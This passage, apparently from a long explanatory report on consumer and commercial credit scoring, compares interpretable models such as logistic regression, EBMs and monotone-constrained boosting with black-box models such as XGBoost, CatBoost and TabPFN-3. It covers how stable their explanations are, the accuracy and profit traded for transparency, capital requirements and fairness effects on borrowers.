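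Independent comparisons are more useful to a lender than a vendor's own test. The largest for US consumer lending is FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), which the nonprofit carried out with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford. The researchers evaluated tools from seven companies, including Zest AI, and open-source tools such as SHAP. They were right to assess fidelity, consistency and usability separately, because a tool can do well on one and badly on another. A lender buying such a tool should ask for the same separate results on its own model and at its own default rate.

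*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) offers a compromise. It trains a black box on all the inputs, uses SHAP to rank them, and then builds an EBM or a penalised logistic tree regression from the top few. The reasons given to the applicant come from the interpretable model, so SHAP's errors can't make them unfaithful, but those errors can still affect which inputs the model uses. If the cut-off falls in the middle of the list, where Lin and Wang found that ranks moved by dozens of places, another random seed might produce a different model.

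### Remedies for unstable reasons

The simplest remedy is averaging. If the variation comes from random sampling within SHAP or LIME, the lender can repeat the calculation on the same model and average the results. Four times as many runs will halve the random error. If it comes from retraining, the lender can average the scores of several models. With Shapley values, an input's contribution to the average score is the average of its contributions to the separate scores, as long as the reference is the same.

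But the lender must then use the averaged model to make the decision as well. If the lender refuses an applicant using one model but takes the reasons from an average of 25, the notice may list a factor that the deciding model barely used. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* offers some indirect support for averaging, since the random forest, which averages many trees, had the most stable LIME explanations of the four models tested. But averaging can't supply missing information, so 25 models trained on the same seven defaulters may agree with each other and still be wrong about the next seven.

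Statistical tests can show whether the order of features in an explanation could be due to chance in the sampling. Suppose repeated sampling puts card use at 7.3 points and income at 7.1, with a standard error of 0.3 for the difference. The order could easily be chance, so the software should keep sampling before ranking one above the other. Ballegeer and colleagues mention two methods that use such tests, S-LIME and RankSHAP, as promising directions, but did not include either in their experiment. These tests address only the explanation method's random error, so they won't show whether a new sample of defaulters would have reversed the order.

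Lin and Wang recommend extra scrutiny before a lender uses a highly ranked but unstable input in a notice. A lender that applied this advice by reporting only the stable reasons could break US law, because the notice might leave out a principal reason for the refusal.

It is better to run such a check before the model goes into use. *Explainable AI for credit risk assessment* proposes a routine diagnostic of this kind and tries it on five credit datasets. The diagnostic measures how stable SHAP and LIME are across repeated random samples and how far the two methods agree. A lender could retrain its model on resampled borrowers and count how often the main reasons for each applicant's refusal change. If two overlapping inputs keep changing places, the lender can merge them or drop one. If the reasons change because there are too few defaulters, it can choose a model with fewer inputs or wait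 for more data.

Explanations can also change because the pool of borrowers changes. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found that XGBoost's AUC held steady at 0.63 to 0.66 over several years while its SHAP explanations became less consistent. Two remedies helped, including regularly replacing the comparison group with more recent borrowers. The rank correlation between explanations was then about 0.89, so roughly one pair of inputs in 18 still changed order. Updating the group keeps the comparison relevant, but two people with identical records who are refused by the same model six months apart can then receive different reasons.

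## How much accuracy does an interpretable credit model give up?

A plain logistic regression ranks borrowers noticeably worse than the best black boxes. In the largest recent comparison, its AUC was 0.035 below that of boosted trees and 0.050 below that of a newer, pretrained kind of model. Milder restrictions reduce accuracy much less. Monotonicity constraints usually lower a boosted model's AUC by about 1% or less, and in a test on LendingClub loans an explainable boosting machine (EBM) slightly beat XGBoost. But many studies overstate how much accuracy transparency gives up, because they compare a black box with a logistic regression that has had far less preparation than a bank's scorecard.

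People who claim that complex models predict default better usually cite a 2015 benchmark by Stefan Lessmann, Bart Baesens and two colleagues, which compared 41 methods on eight retail credit datasets. According to Koklev, random forests and combinations of different models outperformed traditional techniques in that benchmark. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, put the AUC gain at 0.03 to 0.05.

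Three years later, FICO and several universities set a public challenge to train a black-box model on applications for home equity credit lines and then explain it. A Duke University team that included Cynthia Rudin instead entered an additive model that people could read directly, and reported that it was about as accurate as the black boxes. The result comes from one dataset, and both interpretable and black-box models have improved since then.

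### The largest current comparison

The most extensive recent test, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), also includes Lessmann and Baesens among its 13 researchers. They ran 33 methods on 14 datasets, each with between 1,000 and 532,428 borrowers and a default rate from 6.7% to 40%. They split each dataset into five parts and tested every method on each part after training it on the other four. They made 20 attempts to find good settings for the conventional methods but did not tune the pretrained models.

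The table shows averages over the 14 datasets. The third column is average precision, rescaled so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), so lower is better.

| Model | AUC | Rescaled average precision | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.268 | 0.144 |
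| XGBoost | 0.725 | 0.335 | 0.135 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 0.352 | 0.133 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 0.378 | 0.125 |

In 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower, CatBoost correctly ranks the defaulter as riskier in 35 more pairs than logistic regression does, and TabPFN-3 does so in another 15. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13.

Logistic regression looks worse on average precision, which gives more weight to the applicants ranked riskiest. It therefore loses the most accuracy among the applicants a lender refuses.

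The choice of black box matters almost as much as whether to use one. XGBoost, which appears in most of the studies below, had an AUC only 0.011 higher than logistic regression, and the original TabPFN, at 0.703, did worse than logistic regression. The largest test leaves out the most promising interpretable alternative, because none of its 33 methods was an EBM or any other additive model.

A baseline that gives every borrower the dataset's average default rate would have a Brier score of about 0.163. Logistic regression reduces that error by 12%, CatBoost by 18% and TabPFN-3 by 23%.

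However, logistic regression predicts the average default rate most accurately. Its mean PD was within 0.1 percentage points of the true rate, because fitting the intercept makes the two equal on the training data. CatBoost's predictions were 1.3 points too high on average. TabPFN-3's were 1.4 points too low on average, and too low on every dataset. An error of 1.4 points means about 140 unexpected defaults in a portfolio of 10,000 loans. A lender that only ranks applicants can ignore these errors, but a bank that uses the PDs to set its capital would have to recalibrate them first, as Baesens and colleagues recommend.

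### How a pretrained table model predicts

Unlike an ordinary model, which is trained from scratch on the lender's own borrowers, TabPFN-3 is trained in advance on artificial tables. A program generates each table's rows of inputs and outcomes from a different random network of causes and effects, then hides some of the outcomes. The neural network predicts the hidden outcomes from the rows whose outcomes are visible, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the errors. After a very large number of tables, the developers fix the weights permanently.

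To score an applicant, the lender feeds in a single table that contains its past borrowers, with their outcomes, and the applicant, without one. The network returns a PD in one pass, with no further training. In theory, it approximates this sum over all the mechanisms that could have produced the data:

PD = sum of [PD if the mechanism is true × probability of the mechanism, given the past borrowers]

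Suppose there are only two possible mechanisms, one in which high card use raises the risk of default and the applicant's PD is 20%, and another in which it doesn't and the PD is 5%. If the data on past borrowers make the first three times as probable as the second, the applicant's PD is 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 16%.

The network has learned to produce roughly the answer that such a list would give, without working through the list. The quality of that answer depends on how closely real borrowers fit the invented mechanisms, and a mismatch is one possible cause of TabPFN-3's low PDs.

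The early version of TabPFN could handle about 1,000 rows. TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows with up to 200 inputs because it condenses each row into a short summary before comparing rows.

A lender that has to give reasons will find this kind of model harder to use than boosted trees. It has no coefficients or branches fitted to the lender's portfolio, and the past borrowers are an input to every prediction, so replacing some of them could change an applicant's PD and the reasons for it. Baesens and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether explanations stay stable when the table of past borrowers changes, or how far they reflect the lender's own data rather than patterns learned in pretraining.

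### What happens as defaults become rarer

Baesens and colleagues also tested how the gap depends on the default rate. They took the six datasets that had at least 30,000 borrowers and a default rate above 15%, and removed defaulters in about 300 small steps until the rate fell from 15% to 0.25%. They ran all models on their default settings.

| Model | AUC at a default rate of 15% | AUC at a default rate of 0.25% |
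|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 0.689 |
| CatBoost | 0.770 | 0.683 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.783 | 0.718 |

When defaults were scarce, CatBoost's lead of 0.054 over logistic regression disappeared, and TabPFN-3's lead shrank from 0.067 to 0.029. Choosing the simple model therefore gave up less accuracy. The likely reason is that boosted trees have to divide the few remaining defaulters among many leaves, whereas logistic regression estimates one coefficient per input and needs fewer cases.

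Removing defaulters lowers their number as well as their share. The Taiwan card data would have about 4,100 defaulters at the start of this experiment and 59 at the end. A second experiment, which shrank nine datasets but kept their default rates the same, suggests that the number is what matters. At 750 borrowers, of whom roughly 150 would be defaulters in a typical dataset, logistic regression scored 0.673, CatBoost 0.677 and TabPFN-3 0.700. So having less data nearly closed the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost, even though defaults were no rarer.

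Logistic regression's final lead of 0.006 over CatBoost could be due to chance, because few defaulters remained in the test data. TabPFN-3's lead of 0.035 over CatBoost is much less likely to be.

The experiment still isn't a perfect guide to portfolios where defaults are naturally rare, such as loans to large companies. The defaulters who remain after random deletion from a subprime portfolio are ordinary subprime defaulters, but the few large companies that fail may do so for reasons that barely show up in the data. The experiment also excluded the three datasets with the lowest natural default rates, because those rates were already below 15%.

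### The price of monotonicity constraints

A lender that wants to keep boosted trees can at least stop them from rewarding missed payments. Koklev measured what this costs by training each model twice, with and without monotonicity constraints, on the same borrowers and with the same search for settings. The price is the share of the original AUC that the constrained model loses:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) ÷ AUC without constraints

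Losses are percentages of the AUC, so a 1% loss for a model with an AUC of 0.80 is 0.008. A negative loss means that the constraints raised the AUC. The ranges below cover XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The numbers of defaults are estimated from each dataset's size and default rate.

| Dataset | Inputs constrained | Defaults in training data | AUC lost | AUPRC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3 of 8 | 166,000 | 0.0 to 0.1% | −0.1 to 0.6% |
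| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 7,000 | 0.1 to 0.2% | −0.1 to 0.6% |
| Taiwan Credit | 9 of 23 | 4,600 | 0.8 to 1.2% | 0.3 to 1.5% |
| German Credit | 4 of 20 | 210 | −0.5 to 1.1% | 0.1 to 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 41 of 64 | 350 | 2.0 to 2.9% | 13.6 to 16.4% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced accuracy. The Polish companies are the exception, and the AUC understates the loss there. The constrained models ranked companies only a little worse overall, but their AUPRC fell by about a seventh because they were considerably worse at ranking the companies that went bankrupt as the riskiest. Their Brier scores also rose by about 13%.

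Rarity alone can't explain this, since bankruptcies make up 4.7% of the Polish data, not far below the 6.7% default rate in Give Me Some Credit, where the constraints barely reduced accuracy. A shortage of positives can't explain it either, because German Credit has even fewer. Koklev points to the combination of a modest sample and many constraints. The constraints may also have been wrong for some of the 41 financial ratios. For instance, a very high ratio of cash to debt may mean that one company is safe but that another is winding down.

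One of Koklev's tests gives some support to the second explanation. It reversed every constraint, so that a model had to treat a higher income, for example, as a sign of greater risk. Averaged over the five datasets, XGBoost lost 8.6% of its AUC, compared with 0.9% when the constraints pointed the right way. On Give Me Some Credit the loss was 21.2%, enough to reduce an AUC of 0.86 to 0.68. On the Polish data, however, reversing the constraints raised the loss only from 2.3% to about 3.7%, so the directions of those constraints probably contained little information.

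The reversed test also shows that a lender will usually notice if it has applied a constraint to an input whose scale runs backwards, because the drop in accuracy will be large. On German Credit, however, the loss was only 2.5%, and with only 300 borrowers in the test set, it could have been chance.

### Models that people can read in full

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, whose method of choosing inputs the previous section described, reports the most informative credit test of fully readable models. The researchers trained models on LendingClub loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans issued from then until the end of 2018. With all 87 inputs, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.665, XGBoost 0.669 and the EBM 0.674. The order was the same by AUPRC.

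All three models are weak, and they perform similarly. LendingClub had already turned away most applicants, so its borrowers were fairly similar on the things it screened for, which gives any model less variation to use in predicting default.

The EBM needed few inputs. With the top 20, its AUC was 0.672, above that of XGBoost with all 87, and the researchers saw no substantial improvement beyond ten. Those ten are mostly things a loan officer would ask about: credit score, loan amount, income, existing debts, housing and the purpose of the loan. Some of the 87 are separate categories of one question, such as each US state, so the reduction is smaller than it sounds. Penalised logistic tree regression, the model built from short rules, did worse than both the EBM and XGBoost.

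In this case, a lender could leave out the EBM's terms for pairs of inputs and lose almost no performance. Nine pairs improved the model's F1 score by at most 0.4%, and they made it harder to defend. One heatmap implied that high earners who wanted small loans were more likely to default than low earners who wanted large ones, even though the separate curves for income and loan amount both sloped as expected.

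One dataset is limited evidence, but wider tests of additive models on other kinds of data support the same conclusion. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 training runs to find good settings for each. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. This means that an interpretable model isn't always less accurate, though it could still be slightly less accurate on average.

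In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with terms for combinations of inputs. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on TALENT, a large general collection of datasets. They also report that the additive structure was an advantage over LightGBM on data that differed systematically from the training data. Lenders face such differences because they train models on past borrowers and lend to future ones.

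### A scorecard with a boosted correction

Kanziga and colleagues tried to avoid choosing between interpretability and accuracy. Their hybrid starts with a logistic regression, trains XGBoost to predict its errors, and adds part of the predicted error to the regression's probability of default. On the Taiwan card data, the hybrid matched XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.775. The logistic regression alone had an AUC of 0.719.

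How much of it can a lender still read? For each borrower, the researchers calculate what share of the prediction comes from the scorecard:

share = scorecard's PD ÷ (scorecard's PD + size of the correction)

The researchers call a prediction fully interpretable if the share is at least 0.9. Only 6.3% of the Taiwan customers qualified. For 65.1%, the share was below 0.7, and they describe those predictions as driven by machine learning. A lender using this model would have to explain the boosted correction to nearly everyone it refused, unless it refused only the very riskiest people.

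The share is highest for those people, partly because of how the formula works. A correction of five percentage points gives a share of 0.93 for someone with a scorecard PD of 70% but 0.67 for someone with a PD of 10%. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this. The 69.5% default rate in their fully interpretable group is therefore not evidence that the scorecard works especially well for risky borrowers.

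The reported improvement in calibration also overstates the hybrid's advantage, because only the hybrid was corrected for the class weights used in training, which push PDs up. Its Brier score was 0.136, against 0.207 for the logistic regression and 0.177 for XGBoost. The uncorrected weights left both of those models with worse scores than the 0.172 that would have come from giving every customer the average PD. In a second dataset, on who owns a bank account in four East African countries, the researchers recalibrated the logistic regression too. Its Brier score fell from 0.158 to 0.088, close to the hybrid's 0.085.

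### The results by type of restriction

The table lists the comparisons on default data. A minus sign means the restricted model did worse than the flexible one. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), one of the studies in the table, compares XGBoost with two versions of logistic regression on daily account data.

| Restriction | Restricted model against flexible model | Data | Difference in AUC | Source |
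|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logistic regression against CatBoost | 14 datasets | −0.035 | Baesens and colleagues |
| Linear | Logistic regression against TabPFN-3 | 14 datasets | −0.050 | Baesens and colleagues |
| Linear | Logistic regression against XGBoost | Taiwan Credit | −0.056 | Kanziga and colleagues |
| Linear | Logistic regression against XGBoost | LendingClub, later loans | −0.003 | *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* |
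| Linear | Logistic regression against XGBoost | Account behaviour | −0.004 | *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* |
| Linear, with daily histories as inputs | Functional logistic regression against XGBoost | Account behaviour | +0.006 | *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* |
| Additive | EBM against XGBoost | LendingClub, later loans | +0.006 | *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* |
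| Additive, with fewer inputs | EBM with 20 inputs against XGBoost with 87 | LendingClub, later loans | +0.003 | *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* |
| Monotone | Constrained against unconstrained boosting | Five datasets | +0.5% to −2.9% of AUC | Koklev |
| Partly linear | Hybrid against XGBoost | Taiwan Credit | +0.001 | Kanziga and colleagues |

The figures in the linear rows differ by a factor of nearly 20, far more than the difference between kinds of restriction. The results depend heavily on the data and on how the researchers set up the comparison.

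### Was the logistic regression a fair opponent?

Flexible models such as boosted trees can capture nonlinear relationships and interactions between inputs. A binned scorecard can also capture nonlinear relationships, but a logistic regression on unbinned inputs usually doesn't. A study that compares boosted trees with the unbinned regression therefore overstates how much accuracy an interpretable model gives up.

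The 14-dataset comparison seems to do this. Baesens and colleagues rescaled the numerical inputs to the logistic regression but did not bin them, and they filled in missing numbers with the median. A blank answer can be informative, and a scorecard gives blanks their own bin. A missing length of employment, for example, was among the ten most important inputs in all three LendingClub models. After median filling, a decision tree can still partly isolate those borrowers by splitting just below and just above the median, but a straight line can't. The gap of 0.035 is best read as the accuracy lost by using straight lines. A good scorecard probably loses less, though nobody has measured this on the same 14 datasets.

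On the LendingClub data, replacing straight lines with the EBM's curves raised the AUC by 0.009. Adding pairs of inputs had almost no effect, and XGBoost, which can combine any number of inputs, had a lower AUC than the EBM. So on those data, almost all the benefit of flexibility came from curves, which bins can also capture.

Binning doesn't always close the gap, as the Taiwan result shows. Kanziga and colleagues say they binned their inputs and replaced them with weights of evidence, as a bank would, but their logistic regression still trailed XGBoost by 0.056.

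Some published gaps are too large to accept without checking. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.92 for gradient boosting and 0.768 for logistic regression, on inputs that match those of the Home Equity dataset. The logistic regression had a recall of 63% and a precision of 22%. About 20% of borrowers in that dataset default. At that rate, the model would have flagged about 55% of good borrowers to catch 63% of defaulters, which is barely better than guessing and doesn't fit an AUC of 0.768. Either the test data contained far fewer defaults than the full dataset, or something was wrong with the baseline. Either way, the difference of 0.15 is a poor estimate of what a lender would gain by switching to gradient boosting.

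Better inputs can help a linear model as much as a better algorithm does. An ordinary logistic regression uses a handful of summary figures about a borrower, whereas a functional logistic regression uses the borrower's whole history as a curve and is still a weighted sum. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling*, using curves with one value per day raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.900, while XGBoost reached 0.894. With month-end values instead, the AUC was 0.892, not significantly better than the ordinary model's, so the gain came from the daily detail.

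The black-box models in a comparison can also be weak. The models in the LendingClub test of the EBM were not tuned extensively, which probably hurt XGBoost the most because it has the most settings to get wrong. In the 14-dataset test, XGBoost was 0.024 behind CatBoost, even though both are boosted trees. An EBM that beats a lightly tuned XGBoost by 0.006 might well lose to a good CatBoost model or to TabPFN-3.

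### Later borrowers and richer data

Most of these tests shuffle borrowers from all periods together, which overstates the accuracy of credit models, as it does for fraud models. The overstatement is probably largest for flexible models, because they can pick up patterns that hold during the years covered and then fade. Baesens and colleagues used cross-validation throughout and called for tests on later periods. Koklev tested on later loans for only one of the five datasets, leaving out 2016 to separate the training years from the test years.

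That dataset was also from LendingClub, so the two proper tests over time concern the same lender. In both, restricting the model barely affected accuracy. Monotonicity lowered AUC by at most 0.1%, and the EBM did slightly better than the unrestricted model. This fits the finding of Dimitriadis and colleagues that additive models perform well when data shift. But it could just as easily reflect LendingClub's weak inputs, which contain little information for any model to use. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing the same models on the same lender's data twice, once with a random split and once with later borrowers.

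Public datasets may also be too simple for complex models to show an advantage. Give Me Some Credit has ten inputs, and Koklev's version of the LendingClub data has eight. A bank that can see every transaction in a customer's account has many more, and combinations of them might matter. The 14-dataset comparison includes a microlender's data with 2,986 inputs and a proprietary dataset with 759. But the researchers compressed any dataset with more than 99 inputs into at most 99 numerical mixtures before training, which made the comparison feasible for all 33 methods. This removed much of the detail that a flexible model could have used, and it left the logistic regression with inputs that nobody could explain to an applicant.

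The number of inputs doesn't reliably predict the size of the accuracy gap. TabPFN-3's largest relative gain over CatBoost, 5.9%, was on a proprietary dataset with 16 inputs. But the Polish dataset, which has the most inputs in Koklev's test at 64, was the only one where constraints substantially hurt performance. For lenders with hundreds of meaningful inputs, the accuracy lost by using a readable model is still largely unknown.

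### Which gaps are larger than chance?

Koklev's LendingClub test set has 225,277 loans, about 45,000 of them defaults. With that many loans, the gap of 0.003 between logistic regression and XGBoost on this dataset is more than luck, and so is the EBM's lead of 0.009 over logistic regression. On the Taiwan data, the hybrid's advantage over logistic regression has a 95% range of 0.048 to 0.066, but the difference between the hybrid and XGBoost could be zero.

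We can conclude very little from small datasets. With 300 German borrowers in the test set, the 95% range for the effect of constraining XGBoost is from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%. On the Polish data, the range is from a loss of 0.1% to a loss of 4.4%, although the loss of AUPRC there is well above zero.

The number of datasets matters more than the number of borrowers for judging whether a gap will appear at another lender. Baesens and colleagues compared the rankings of four leading models across their 14 datasets. TabPFN-3 ranked significantly ahead of the other three, but the test found no significant difference between CatBoost and logistic regression. A rank-based test on 14 datasets can easily miss a real difference, so the two models may still differ in accuracy. Even so, the result means that not every lender can count on CatBoost's average lead of 0.035.

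TabPFN-3 had an estimated 87% chance of beating logistic regression by more than 0.01, the threshold for a lead large enough to matter, but only a 57% chance of beating CatBoost by that much.

Koklev's ranges don't reflect how the results would vary with different training data, because they come from a single training-test split of each dataset. The Polish training data contained only 350 bankruptcies, so a different sample of companies could have produced a noticeably different loss of accuracy.

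## Who bears the cost of a simpler credit model?

A less accurate credit model harms applicants as well as the lender, because the lender approves more people who will default, refuses more who would have repaid, or both. The most direct estimate is that using a modern interpretable model lowers a lender's annual return by up to about 0.2 percentage points. This estimate excludes the extra cost of checking a black box, which hardly anyone has measured. Studies of borrowers give little support to the idea that simpler models are fairer, though most of these studies tested very simple models.

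### When a small difference in AUC is worth money

The AUC covers every possible threshold, but a lender uses only one or a few. If two models differ only in their scores for people whom both would approve at the same interest rate, the lender earns nothing extra from the more accurate one.

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a FinRegLab study funded by JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, covers 424,546 US credit accounts, of which 2.25% defaulted. Zhao and Cochran used the same credit bureau data to build a logistic regression with an AUC of 0.865 and an XGBoost model with an AUC of 0.883. At a probability of default (PD) cut-off of 3%, typical of a mainstream lender, the logistic regression approved 65.2% of all borrowers and 12.4% of the defaulters, while XGBoost approved 67.7% of all borrowers and 11.2% of the defaulters.

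Suppose 100,000 such people each ask for $10,000, and 2,250 of them would default. The lender loses $7,500 on each default and earns $232 on each repaid loan, so it breaks even on loans with a PD of 3%. With the logistic regression, it lends to 64,901 people who repay and 279 who default, and makes $12.96 million. With XGBoost, it lends to 67,407 who repay and 253 who default, and makes $13.74 million, or 6% more.

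The table repeats the calculation for higher cut-offs, each with its own break-even margin.

| PD cut-off | Profit on a repaid loan | Extra good borrowers approved by XGBoost | Defaults avoided | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $232 | 2,506 | 26 | $0.78 million (6.0%) |
| 5% | $395 | 1,191 | 71 | $1.00 million (3.9%) |
| 7% | $565 | 275 | 105 | $0.94 million (2.4%) |

At the 3% cut-off, three quarters of the more complex model's extra profit comes from lending to more good borrowers. With the simpler model, the lender loses that profit, and 2,506 people who would have repaid don't get a loan, at least from this lender. At 7%, most of the extra profit comes from avoiding defaults, so the simpler model hurts the lender and people who take on debts they can't repay.

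The amount lost after a default matters as much as the cut-off. If the lender lost only $2,500 per default, and its break-even margin fell to match, the gain at the 3% cut-off would shrink to about $260,000. Loan size also matters, because refusing the 26 avoided defaulters would have saved $975,000 instead of $195,000 if each had applied for $50,000.

A higher AUC can also fail to increase profit. Zhao and Cochran built another pair of models from a traditional credit score and bank account data, and the XGBoost model's AUC was 0.002 higher than the other model's. At the 3% cut-off and the same margin, XGBoost would refuse 623 more good borrowers to avoid 17 defaults, leaving the lender slightly worse off.

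These calculations assume that every repaid loan is equally profitable. Zhao and Cochran point out that a card issuer that earns its money from customers who carry a balance might prefer a model that ranks moderately risky people well, even if its overall AUC is lower. Their data also cover only people who had obtained credit, so approval rates would be lower among real applicants. There are also better interpretable models than logistic regression.

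### A gap of 15 to 20 basis points

A study of more than 50,000 one-year credit exposures does include better interpretable models. Its data, from a large trade credit insurer, cover European companies with assets above €1 million. The researchers trained twelve kinds of model on 2019 data, with some extra defaults from the two years before, and tested them on data from 2020 to 2022. They dropped any model that could not meet the European Central Bank's minimum of seven distinct risk grades, including the random forest, which produced only four.

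The study then simulated lending €100 to every company whose grade was good enough. The interest covered the cost of funds, a risk premium equal to the company's probability of default (PD), and a commercial margin of 0.5%. A company with a PD of 1% would earn the lender €1.50 after the cost of funds if it repaid. If it defaulted, the lender would lose 45% of the principal and interest, or about €47.50.

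The most profitable black box, a neural network, returned 15 to 20 basis points (0.15 to 0.20 percentage points) a year more than the best interpretable models, an EBM and GAMI-Net. On €100 million of loans, that gap is worth €150,000 to €200,000 a year. GAMI-Net, like the EBM, is a sum of curves, but it learns them with small neural networks. Logistic regression and other older methods returned around 25 to 30 basis points less than the black box. The EBM and GAMI-Net did as well as the tree-based black boxes, including XGBoost, so the whole cost of choosing either one comes from giving up the neural network.

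That neural network had one of the lowest AUCs, while XGBoost had the highest and the EBM came close behind. LightGBM ranked companies well but earned poor returns. The researchers don't explain this mismatch between AUC and returns. One likely reason is that AUC doesn't measure the size of the PDs, which in this simulation determine both who gets a loan and at what interest rate. If a model overestimates a safe company's risk, the lender charges that company more, and the simulated company always accepts. The researchers capped the risk premium to limit this effect, but some of the neural network's advantage may still come from interest rates that real customers would refuse.

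The gap in returns between the models grew as the lender accepted more risk. It largely disappeared for a cautious lender, which rejects most companies, and at the strictest limit in the comparison GAMI-Net produced a higher return than any black box. A lender that takes more risk accepts more companies whose risk is hard to judge, so its choice of model matters more.

Monotonicity constraints on ten of the 35 inputs did not reduce the additive models' returns. But these results come from one insurer's data during the pandemic, and the researchers give no margin of error for the returns. A cost of 15 to 20 basis points is plausible, but a consumer lender could not use that figure in its budget.

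### Capital requirements

A more accurate model can also reduce the capital a bank is required to hold, if the bank uses its own PDs to set that requirement. In *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, a study for the Bank of Spain, Alonso and Carbó (2021) compared XGBoost with Lasso, a penalised logistic regression, using about 75,000 loans from a large Spanish bank. They estimated that capital requirements were 12.4% to 17% lower with XGBoost, depending on the type of loan.

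Alonso and Carbó trained XGBoost and Lasso models on about 60,000 loans, then used each model to sort the other 15,000 into 50 groups by probability of default (PD). Supervisors want the loans within a group to be similarly risky and the groups to differ from each other, so Alonso and Carbó reduced the number of groups until the groups met both conditions. This left eight groups for XGBoost and six for Lasso. Lasso had given a large share of the loans almost the same PD, about 1.5%, and couldn't separate them further.

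Sorting loans into finer risk groups reduces the capital a bank must hold, because the requirement rises steeply at low probabilities of default (PDs) and then flattens. Under the Basel formula for home loans, a loan with a PD of 1.5% requires about €2.61 of capital per €100 if the bank loses 20% of the loan after a default. Suppose a better model separates these loans into two equal groups, one with a PD of 0.5% and the other with 2.5%. The groups require €1.25 and €3.58 per €100, an average of about €2.41, which is nearly 8% less for the same average PD.

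A 17% saving in capital is worth much less than a 17% gain in profit. If a bank holds €5 of capital per €100 lent, and capital costs it ten percentage points a year more than other funding, the savings are worth roughly 6 to 9 basis points of the amount lent each year. The comparison doesn't show that a bank needs a black box to achieve these savings, because an EBM might identify the low-risk loans just as well.

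Lower capital requirements are only a benefit if the probabilities of default (PDs) are right. A model whose PDs are too low also saves capital, and taxpayers or depositors may bear the cost if the bank then fails. Alonso and Carbó conclude that supervisors need to investigate the risks of these models thoroughly.

### Which borrowers do monotonicity constraints affect?

Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and two colleagues later tested a milder restriction in *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, training XGBoost on LendingClub loans with and without monotonicity constraints. In *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, two of the four, de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, describe the accuracy lost as a difference "in the second decimal". That seems larger than the loss of at most 0.1% that Koklev found, also on LendingClub data, though Koklev constrained only three inputs.

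The constraints pulled predicted probabilities of default (PDs) towards the average, lowering high PDs and raising low ones. According to de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, the borrowers whose low PDs rose were often younger and had higher incomes. The most important inputs, including income, credit score and the length of the loan, stayed largely the same.

The effect on an applicant depends on how the lender uses the PD. Suppose the lender rejects applicants with a PD above 12%, and the constraints move one applicant from 13% to 11% and another from 3% to 4%. The first now gets a loan and the second still does, so nobody loses access. But if the lender prices by risk, the second applicant pays more. The researchers conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access to credit, but that does not rule out higher prices for safe borrowers.

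PDs fell more for people who went on to default than for those who repaid. This can be only part of the explanation for the lost accuracy, although the researchers say it would explain it. Defaulters tend to have high PDs, so any shift towards the average lowers theirs the most. If every PD shifted in proportion, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUC. The AUC can fall only if some borrowers who repaid moved above others who defaulted in the PD ranking. The researchers don't identify these borrowers, although they lose most from the constraints.

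### Are simpler models fairer?

The best-known evidence that complex models can widen inequality comes from US mortgages. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default with traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the machine-learning models. In a simulated market, these models also increased differences in interest rates between and within groups.

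A complex model can produce this result in two ways. It can infer a borrower's race from other inputs, which the researchers call triangulation, or it can fit the real relationship between the inputs and default more closely. They attribute most of the effect to the closer fit. For example, if risk rises sharply at very low incomes, a straight line underestimates it there. A group with more people on very low incomes benefits from that error until a flexible model corrects it.

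Zhao and Cochran found a more encouraging pattern in approvals, which the table shows for their two credit bureau models at the 3% cut-off.

| Group | Approved by logistic regression | Approved by XGBoost | Defaulters approved, logistic regression | Defaulters approved, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic | 56.7% | 60.2% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
| White | 69.0% | 71.5% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
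| Income up to $51,000 | 40.3% | 43.0% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| Income above $51,000 | 69.9% | 72.3% | 14.7% | 13.4% |
| Recent serious credit problem | 8.5% | 13.1% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

Every group gained approvals under XGBoost, and the gap between white borrowers and Black and Hispanic borrowers narrowed from 12.3 to 11.3 percentage points. The largest gain went to people with recent credit problems, such as a payment at least 60 days late in the past six months. The logistic regression refused nearly all of them, while XGBoost was better at finding those who would repay. At the 7% cut-off, however, XGBoost approved slightly fewer people on lower incomes than the logistic regression did (61.4% against 62.3%), but also far fewer of the defaulters among them (17.6% against 22.9%).

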